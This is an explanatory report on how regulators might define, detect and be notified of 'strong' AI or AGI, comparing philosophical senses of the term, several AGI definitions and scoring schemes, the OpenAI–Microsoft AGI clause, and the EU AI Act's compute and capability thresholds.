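# Recognising and reporting "strong" AI: how regulators could define it, detect it and be told in time

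## What does "strong" AI mean?

Engineers and policymakers mostly use "strong AI" to mean an AI system that equals or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, programming and planning. Philosophers use it for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally think and understand.

The capability meaning has become a practical matter for governments. A regulator that wants extra safeguards around very capable systems must define which systems it means, find them, and hear about them early enough to act. This is hard because developers keep changing their systems. A product on sale in January may be much more capable by December after a series of updates, none of which seemed important at the time.

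### Searle's strong AI

The philosophical meaning comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which distinguished weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI is the view that a computer is a powerful tool for stating precise hypotheses about the mind and testing them. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and that its program also explains how people understand things. Searle did not object to weak AI, and he named strong AI in order to argue against it. His main example was the story-reading software of Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one sample story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Programs of this kind could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never states this.

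In his Chinese room argument, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, which are questions, though he doesn't know it. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. One common objection, the "systems reply", grants that the man understands no Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If the objector then says that some subsystem inside the man understands it, Searle replies that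 the only evidence for this is the correct output, and whether correct output proves understanding is the point in dispute.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a computer program could understand anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer cannot produce real understanding of language, from a broader one, that minds must result from biological processes. For regulation, both conclusions matter less than the thought experiment's assumption that the room gives perfect answers. Even if Searle is right, his argument does not limit what a program can do, and a program that understands nothing might still find the flaws in a power company's software. A regulator worried about the damage can therefore leave open whether the machine understands.

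### Testing for a mind and testing for ability

Searle later recast his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and researchers now mostly study the question in that form. If a legislature wrote his sense of "strong" AI into law, an inspector would therefore need a test for consciousness. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that the question of whether an AI is conscious is currently intractable, because scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness on which to base such a test. Consciousness is hard to identify even in people. Doctors misdiagnose some unresponsive patients who are aware, and theories disagree about whether consciousness begins before or after birth.

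Asking a system whether it is conscious is little help, because developers train language models to imitate human writing, which is full of reports of inner experience, and then usually steer how the models talk about themselves. Comșa quotes a flat denial of consciousness from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and thinks this steering very likely produced it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness into levels, according to whether they take consciousness to depend on outward behaviour, computation, the internal causal structure of the machine, the organisation of a living body, or a body's interactions with its environment. Users of the paper's statistical model decide how much credence to give each level and how well a given system meets that level's indicators. For current language models, different settings produced probabilities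 of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures illustrate sensitivity to assumptions and are not a measured range. An inspector's choice of theory would therefore affect the result as much as anything she found in the machine.

Ability is easier to examine than consciousness. An inspector can set a task, fix the tools and time allowed, and score the result. Two inspectors who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree that a program ran or that a proof was valid. However, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes doubts about whether exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, mean much when a machine sits them, and whether leading benchmarks track flexible intelligence at all. A regulator can therefore test particular abilities with some confidence, but must use judgement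 to decide whether the results show ability across "most cognitive tasks".

Regulators may still have to consider whether AI systems are conscious. Chandaria and colleagues observe that if people wrongly came to regard AI systems as conscious and gave them rights, the law might forbid the intrusive monitoring and deceptive tests used in safety work. The opposite mistake might permit suffering on a very large scale. They also argue, in what they concede is the most speculative part of their paper, that the features theorists associate with consciousness overlap with those that general intelligence requires. If they are right, the same systems will increasingly raise questions about both, though a high score on an ability test would still not settle whether a system is conscious.

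### Broad ability, AGI and superintelligence

"Strong AI" still has several meanings. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines the term by capability. Weak AI is narrower than human intelligence, for instance because it is confined to fixed tasks, while strong AI is closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a technical survey, reserves "strong AI" for machines with real mental states and treats AGI as fundamentally different. The Institute for Law & AI found that the term is also used for all AI at or above human level. Anyone who finds the term in a policy document has to check which meaning the writer intended.

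Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is now the more usual name for strong AI in the capability sense. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) it spread gradually through a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* and a conference series that has run since 2006. It has no agreed definition. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term's familiarity creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who mean different things by it, some economic and some psychological.

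Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. Most definitions describe it as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity and social skill.

AI systems' abilities are too uneven for these terms to mark successive steps, with a single moment at which a system reaches the human one. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes models that excel in complex settings yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. For this reason, *Generative AI vs. AGI* avoids the phrase "human-level" and proposes "human-capable" for systems at least as intelligent as people in each significant respect. If "strong" means good at most things, a system may qualify while still making childish mistakes. If it means good at everything that matters, a system qualifies only once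 it has overcome its last important weakness, which could be a mundane one.

### How developers build a system and then change it

A present-day system starts with a model, a neural network made up of a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In a large first training run, the developer's computers pass huge quantities of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One definition of a "frontier model" in the Institute for Law & AI review uses 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, as an example of where the category might start. A run of this size uses a great deal of hardware and has a start date, an end date and a bill, so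 it is the closest the process comes to a visible event.

Developers then train the network further with other methods, together called post-training. They may fine-tune it on worked examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a program that passes its tests. According to heise online, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage.

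People almost always use an AI model as part of a system, which also includes the model's instructions, its memory, tools such as web search, and other software. The software that supplies the tools and memory and lets the model attempt a task repeatedly is called the harness. A better harness can raise performance without further training or any other change to the model. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem one time in five. Its developer adds a harness that allows ten attempts, runs each through an automatic checker and submits the first that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the system now solves about 89% of the problems. In practice there would still be a gain, but probably a smaller one, because real attempts tend to fail for shared reasons.

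Developers can get a similar effect by letting the model use more computation on each answer, for example by working through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This is called inference-time scaling. It does not add to the model's training compute, because the extra computation happens when someone uses the model.

The developer eventually trains a successor, which may be a new network from a fresh training run or the old network after much further training. It may keep the same product name. Deciding when the law should treat the successor as a new system is a separate problem.

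### Why no single event announces a strong system

Any rule that compares each version only with the one before it can miss small changes of this kind as they add up. Suppose a system fails at 80% of a set of difficult tasks, and each update removes a fifth of the remaining failures. After eight updates it fails at about 13%. The largest gain, from the first update, is 16 percentage points, so a rule that required a new examination after any jump of 20 points would never apply.

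Some of the changes also happen outside the developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI points to models that show no hazardous abilities in their initial evaluations but that other people later reuse or recombine in ways that could do significant harm. An accurate inspection on the day of release would have found no hazardous abilities in these models.

Observers also get used to each advance, and the same review warns that "real AGI" always seems to be around the corner and hardly ever a system already in use. A regulator who waits for general agreement that strong AI has arrived may never get it, or may get it only years after a system with still uneven abilities became dangerous in one field.

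### The regulator's three tasks

A legal definition of "strong" AI usually sets a threshold, a stated level at which extra duties or safeguards begin. The threshold can be based on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts, or on ability, which is closer to the actual worry but harder to measure. The Institute for Law & AI, using criteria from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, says a good legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These criteria conflict, since a precise number is easy to apply but quickly goes out of date.

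Someone then has to detect whether a given system exceeds the threshold, and keep checking because systems change after release. The usual method is a capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do when the tester tries to get the most out of it, rather than what it does in ordinary use.

The regulator also has to be told in time, because the developer will normally know first. The developer runs the training, sees the early results and can use a model inside the company before any customer has access, which is known as internal use. Unless the developer has a duty to report a new ability, or chooses to, the regulator may learn of it from a product launch or an accident.

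A threshold that is too low or too broad burdens developers of harmless systems with testing costs, paperwork and delay, and officials spend their time on the wrong systems. One that is too high or too narrow lets a dangerous system go unexamined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, calls a similar tension over timing an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

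The Institute for Law & AI gives an example of each mistake from older technologies. In the 1990s, United States export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. Even so, the controls became steadily worse at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they held back American manufacturers. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was too narrow. It banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a weapon that could travel through space without, strictly speaking, entering orbit.

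The two mistakes also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A company with a harmless product and a heavy compliance bill will complain at once, with figures. Nobody complains when a dangerous system falls below the threshold, and the regulator may first learn of it after it has done harm.

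## Which definitions of AGI could a regulator apply?

A law that imposed duties on AGI developers would need a definition that an official could apply to a particular system at a particular time. Most existing definitions have other purposes, such as stating a company's mission or tracking research. Several serve those purposes well but would make poor law.

A regulator needs five things from a definition of AGI. It must be measurable, meaning that a system could fail some test for it. Different assessors should reach the same answer about the same system. The definition must apply before harm occurs, while safeguards can still help. It must be hard to game. Officials need a way to revise it as the technology changes without changing the results of past cases.

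A company that is raising money has a reason to inflate its score and announce AGI, but it also has a reason to keep the score down if AGI would bring audits and limits on release. Most of the definitions below were designed to guard against inflated scores, the usual problem with published benchmarks. A regulator would have to worry at least as much about scores that are too low.

### OpenAI's charter

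OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A regulator would have to define several of these terms before applying it. The humans could be average workers or the best in each trade, and a system could outperform them in quality, speed or price. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose desk work accounts for 60% of a country's wages but only 40% of its jobs. A system that outperformed people at all desk work would qualify if "most" referred to wages, but not if it referred to jobs. The charter does not exclude physical work, so a highly intelligent system might fail to qualify because it cannot lay bricks or lift a patient.

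Small changes in wording matter a great deal in definitions of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The dates may well prove wrong, but the forecasts are 69 years apart for two descriptions that sound nearly the same.

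A regulator using the charter definition would also recognise AGI late. The convincing way to show that a system outperforms people at most work is to let employers try it, and by then it is in use across the economy. The charter has an earlier trigger, but for a different purpose: OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does, and gives as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A regulator could act on such a forecast in time, but two assessors would seldom produce the same one.

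Companies can game the definition. Aguilera Briones observes that one firm can present AGI as near when it is raising capital and as distant when it wants to avoid regulation. OpenAI can also change how much importance it gives the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Sam Altman, its chief executive, published in April 2026 emphasise AGI less than the charter did. A statute that copied the charter's words would at least keep them fixed, while one that referred to "AGI as OpenAI defines it" would let the company control the threshold.

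The charter's definition has the advantage of describing something that people outside the industry care about. A labour ministry planning for mass unemployment could reasonably start from it. It is less useful to an agency worried about cyberattacks, because a system could be extremely good at attacking computers while still being unable to do most jobs.

### Google DeepMind's levels and their successor

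In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that grades AI systems by performance and separates narrow systems from general ones, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describes the performance levels. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, with Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go as examples of Virtuoso Narrow AI and no general system at Expert or above. The general chatbots of about 2024 counted only as Emerging AGI. Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier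 writers meant by AGI.

Levels suit a regulator better than a single threshold. A law could require a simple notice at one level and an outside audit at the next, so misjudging a system's level would have smaller consequences. The scheme also treats autonomy separately, so a system can qualify by performing well when a person prompts it.

Morris and colleagues described what a future set of tests should be like but did not supply one, so two assessors who picked different tasks could put the same system on different levels, and each could defend her choice. The horizontal side of the grid is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that it treats generality as a matter of yes or no. They propose five degrees of breadth, and at the fourth a system can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. The 2024 paper on specialised generalists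 instead adds a middle column for general systems with an expert speciality, such as medicine. Both changes address the problem that a system may be excellent in a third of all fields, passable in another third and poor in the rest.

Google DeepMind has since produced a more detailed scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

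Testers would give a system many tasks for each of ten faculties. They would keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

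This answers much of the complaint about assessors choosing their own tasks. It also changes the comparison group from skilled adults, used in the 2023 levels, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system that translates contracts worse than most translators could still beat nearly everyone in a general sample. If a law set the threshold at the 50th percentile but left the choice of sample to a guidance document, an official could substantially change the performance required by revising the guidance.

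Nobody can run the full examination yet. Burnell and colleagues judge the existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to build better ones. Requiring a good score on every faculty would also let a developer stay below the threshold by leaving just one faculty weak.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving regulators a checklist. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It scores a system out of ten on each of ten broad abilities from that model, and a system that scores 100% counts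 as an AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

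Each ability breaks down into smaller ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, a system can earn four points for induction (working out a hidden rule), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. In one planning problem, it has to plan a two-week trip to three European cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. To test long-term storage, a tester might ask the system to repeat an address it was given earlier in the day. Both OpenAI models scored zero on long-term storage because they failed to keep new information in this way.

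The questions are concrete, and an assessor can see exactly where a system lost points, but two assessors might still disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam, to guard against developers training models on the exam questions. Assessors use the best tests available at the time and judge for themselves whether a system has mastered each task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that scores may differ between assessors, and leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. A company facing heavy duties because of its score would hire its own grader and challenge the result in court.

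The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Adding them gives GPT-5 57%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives it 0% because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. This is good advice for researchers, but a legal threshold still needs a rule for turning those scores into a yes or no.

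*A bad definition of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic complaint that GPT-5 lacks something most people have, that its odd behaviour shows this, and that nobody has yet defined what is missing. The essay may be right, but an inspector could not check for an undefined quality. Even a checklist that misses something real is easier to correct than an inspector's impression.

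The more serious difficulty for a regulator is that an AI system could be dangerous without a high AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe other kinds of AI that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer a new infectious pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complicated attacks on power grids or banks. Neither needs some of the abilities that count towards the score, such as hearing a musical rhythm or remembering a film from last week. A law that applied only to systems scoring 100%, or even 80%, might not cover either until after it had done damage.

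The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Adding stability and durable learning

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), also published that October, raised two objections to the ten-part score. Equal weights make slow reactions count as much against a system as having no lasting memory. Testing only once also doesn't show whether an ability will still be there the next day.

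Reynolds bases his alternative on an idea from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species share a cluster of traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction keep the traits together. Philosophers call this a homeostatic property cluster. He thinks general intelligence is similar, so a generally intelligent system must have abilities that hold together when conditions change.

He first replaces the equal weights with λ*g* + (1 − λ)*s* for each ability, where *g* reflects how closely the ability correlates with general intelligence in human test data, *s* is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for long-term memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

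Applying these weights to GPT-5's published scores raises its total from 57% to about 64%, because weights based on human test data count memory storage, GPT-5's worst failing, for less than before. This is a strange result given his objection that a system with no lasting memory is missing something essential. His proposal must therefore rely almost entirely on its other half to address that objection.

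That half consists of three stability measures, each between 0 and 1. Profile stability checks whether a system's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern after a delay, without its usual tools, or with reworded questions. Because it measures only the pattern, it would still be perfect if every score fell by half, so Reynolds requires testers to report the drop separately. Durable learning measures how much of a lesson survives in a fresh session after one day, three days and seven days. A system that scored 80% immediately after a lesson and 40% at each later test would get 0.5. Error correction measures whether a system improves over several attempts with minimal feedback.

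The overall stability score is the cube root of the three measures multiplied together, so one bad result lowers it sharply. For example, measures of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of about 0.55. Reynolds sketches three regulatory tiers and stresses that the numbers are placeholders.

- Tier A covers systems with a weighted ability score above 60% and stability above 0.75. Their developers would carry out quarterly capability assessments and publish transparency reports.
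- Tier B starts at 75% and 0.85, and also requires durable learning above 0.7 after three days. It brings independent safety audits, testing by outsiders who try to make the system misbehave, and public disclosure of the results.
- Tier C starts at 90% and 0.9, with each stability measure above a level calibrated on people. It adds restrictions on deployment and an assessment of the effects on society.

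This is the only proposal here that specifies what a developer would have to do at each level. It also has the most careful protection against cheating. Testers announce in advance the kinds of disruption they may use, choose the actual disruptions by lottery, and publish the random seeds afterwards so that others can check the draw.

However, requiring stability as well as ability creates a large gap. Even with perfect marks on the other two measures, a system whose durable learning is below 0.42 cannot reach the 0.75 needed for Tier A, because 0.42 is about 0.75 cubed. A system that forgot everything between sessions would therefore escape quarterly monitoring, even if it could hack into a bank. Reynolds's durable-learning test also removes tools and stored context, so a system that kept its memory in an outside database would score near zero, even though it remembered its customers in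 normal use. The lottery doesn't address this, because it is meant to catch developers who inflate their scores.

Reynolds disagrees with Burnell and colleagues about what to test. Reynolds would score systems with their aids reduced or removed, so a system that gets 90% with aids and 45% without them would score 45%. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that a better harness then makes the same model look more intelligent. A psychologist may prefer Reynolds's approach, but testing the whole system seems better for a regulator, since someone who attacks a hospital's network will use the tools too.

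### Judging the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones proposes DAF-AGI, a procedure for deciding whether a given definition is fit to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. An assessor rates the definition high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. The procedure deliberately does not combine these ratings into a total score.

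The definition in OpenAI's charter rates partial on all five criteria. The 2023 DeepMind levels rate high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the other three. The Hendrycks definition rates high on testability, breadth and standard of comparison.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns to do things it was not prepared for. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are unfamiliar but easy for people. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set of the second version, and newer systems have scored far higher. Chollet's group had openly replaced the first version with this harder one after developers beat the first by using large amounts of computing power. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so a regulator who revised a test in this way would need a rule for systems that had passed or failed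 the old one.

Aguilera Briones tests the framework on the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports this argument only if the person making it can choose the tasks. The Hendrycks definition also uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark, but current systems don't meet it because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities. People using different definitions could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

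The ratings are one person's opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and says nobody has checked whether independent assessors would agree. The framework is also meant to identify definitions that can settle a public dispute, while a safety regulator has a different purpose. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a rule meant to trigger early protection can reasonably tolerate false alarms.

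A regulator could immediately use an audit of who controls a definition. The audit records who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who gains from a particular outcome. These questions matter more when a large sum of money depends on whether a system meets the definition, as it did for OpenAI and Microsoft.

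### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

OpenAI and its largest commercial partner wrote AGI into their agreement and changed the arrangement twice in seven years. According to Aguilera Briones, who relies on press reports and the companies' later disclosures, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI would therefore have judged its own system while having a financial interest in the answer.

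Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Microsoft also had a financial test, which counted an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. An advantage of the test is that accountants can measure profit and will usually get similar answers once they agree on the rules. But it would be nearly useless as a safety threshold, because profit comes after customers have used a product, sometimes years after, and a dangerous system used only inside the company earns nothing. A company can also postpone profit by cutting prices or spending more on computers.

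In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that, until AGI, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI would still declare that AGI had arrived, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Having someone other than OpenAI check the claim was a clear improvement, but the panel would still need a test. Without one, experts who favoured the charter's definition and experts who favoured Chollet's puzzles could in good faith vote differently on the same system.

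The panel may never have to decide. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents do not include the reasons or make clear whether the panel still has any function. Two well-advised companies with a great deal of money at stake first changed who would apply the definition and then stopped making payments depend on it, but the public record does not establish that they tried the AGI clause and found it unworkable.

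The two parties could renegotiate because no one else was involved. A legislature that attached duties to AGI could not simply do the same when the term became awkward, and if it did, the people the law protected would not take part in the negotiation.

### Does the term belong in law?

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, uses the term AGI as the basis for policy. Because the term is vague, the essay divides AGI into bands. Weak AGI performs tasks at an average human level, and partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. Full AGI can do roughly all human intellectual work autonomously at expert level or better, and also learns efficiently. A regulator needs a name for whatever it prohibits, and a list of particular hazards is not enough if the worry is general ability itself, because a system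 that can plan, persuade, write software and learn new subjects may find a way to cause harm that nobody listed.

Supporters can add that legislatures often give a disputed word a fixed meaning for a single statute, and that the present confusion is therefore a reason to write a better definition. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that the lack of a clear framework for measuring progress risks hindering responsible governance.

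The opposing case starts from the fact that people mean different things by AGI, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues called an illusion of consensus. Aguilera Briones thinks more evidence about what systems can do won't settle the disagreement, because people differ over which abilities matter. Whoever chooses the definition then has considerable power over company valuations and over when regulation begins. Countries without large AI companies may have to adopt a threshold written elsewhere. The paper's example is 19 Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of world output and receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. Aguilera Briones doesn't want each country to invent its own definition, but wants them all to be able to examine a foreign one, dispute it and refuse later changes.

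Timing also supports the opponents' case. If systems that can help cause a pandemic may arrive before AGI, a law aimed at AGI is a poor defence against pandemics. Broad ability may still be dangerous, but a law about it cannot replace rules for specific dangers.

A legal definition of AGI needs to be more precise when the consequences of meeting it are more serious. If a developer only has to send the regulator a profile of its system's abilities, a low, rough threshold would do, because a false alarm only creates some paperwork. A ban or a large transfer of money needs a definition that would survive a determined legal challenge, and none of the candidates is close to that. If a legislature writes its own test, using the word AGI adds little and risks readers assuming one of its other meanings. Several laws avoid the word and use substitutes such as training compute.

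### The claim for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that Astra qualified as AGI. Days earlier, Altman had said that the term was poorly defined. The two statements are compatible, since a model can qualify under a loose enough definition, but they give a regulator little basis for deciding whether a model is AGI.

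ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, despite the system's results on its latest test, ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation's position is reasonable, because failing puzzles that are easy for people is good evidence that a system lacks something, but passing them is weaker evidence that it lacks nothing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed that Astra was AGI. He co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which would require full marks in all ten abilities.

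Under OpenAI's own charter, the claim would need evidence about work across the economy, which puzzle scores cannot provide. The table shows what each definition would require of Astra and where data are missing.

| Definition | What Astra would have to show | Published evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Data missing: no measurement across most kinds of work | Undecided |
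| Reported profit test | Ability to generate $100 billion in profit | Data missing: no profit figure for Astra | Undecided |
| DeepMind's 2023 levels | For Competent AGI, at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks | Data missing: no agreed set of tasks | Undecided |
| Burnell and colleagues | A position relative to the human sample on each of ten faculties, with no fixed pass mark for AGI | Data missing: in March 2026 the tests had large gaps | No profile |
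| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Data missing: in August 2026 the project website covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Undecided |
| Reynolds | For Tier C, a weighted score above 90% and stability above 0.9 | Data missing: no stability or durable-learning results | Undecided |
| *Keep the Future Human*, full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks, autonomously and at expert level | Data missing: no test of that breadth | Undecided |
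| Chollet's definition | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which differ greatly with the harness | Strong evidence of the ability; ARC Prize does not claim AGI |
| DAF-AGI | Nothing directly: it assesses the definition behind a claim and who certifies the result | The claim came from the company that sells Astra | No verdict on the system; independent certification missing |

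## What do laws and developers measure instead?

The laws now in force for the most capable AI models do not require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. American states define the models they cover by how much computation went into training. The European Union uses computation too, but also compares a model with the most advanced ones. AI companies watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers. These measures are all easier to apply than a definition of strong AI, but they can still miss a dangerous system.

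### The European category

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose AI models" and stricter ones for those "with systemic risk". Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

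The meaning of "significant generality" is open to dispute, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

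Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect must come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so whether a model belongs in the strict category depends largely on how capable other models are.

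Under Article 51, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to evaluate whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The law also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the text as of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page has the same figure.

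The European Commission explains that, until it specifies other tests, a developer has to notify it only when a model reaches the presumption's compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can specify those tests through delegated acts, which are secondary laws adopted under the Act. Until then, a developer whose model performed exceptionally well after a modest training run would have no automatic duty to notify, even if the model belonged in the category.

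### Getting out of the category, and being put in it

A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a very capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk that still exists. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the model leaves the category, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

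The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the Act's criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

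The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, notes that a model below the threshold might still pose systemic risks through its reach or through "scaffolding", another word for the harness. A better harness doesn't change the compute figure, but Annex XIII lets officials take a model's tools into account.

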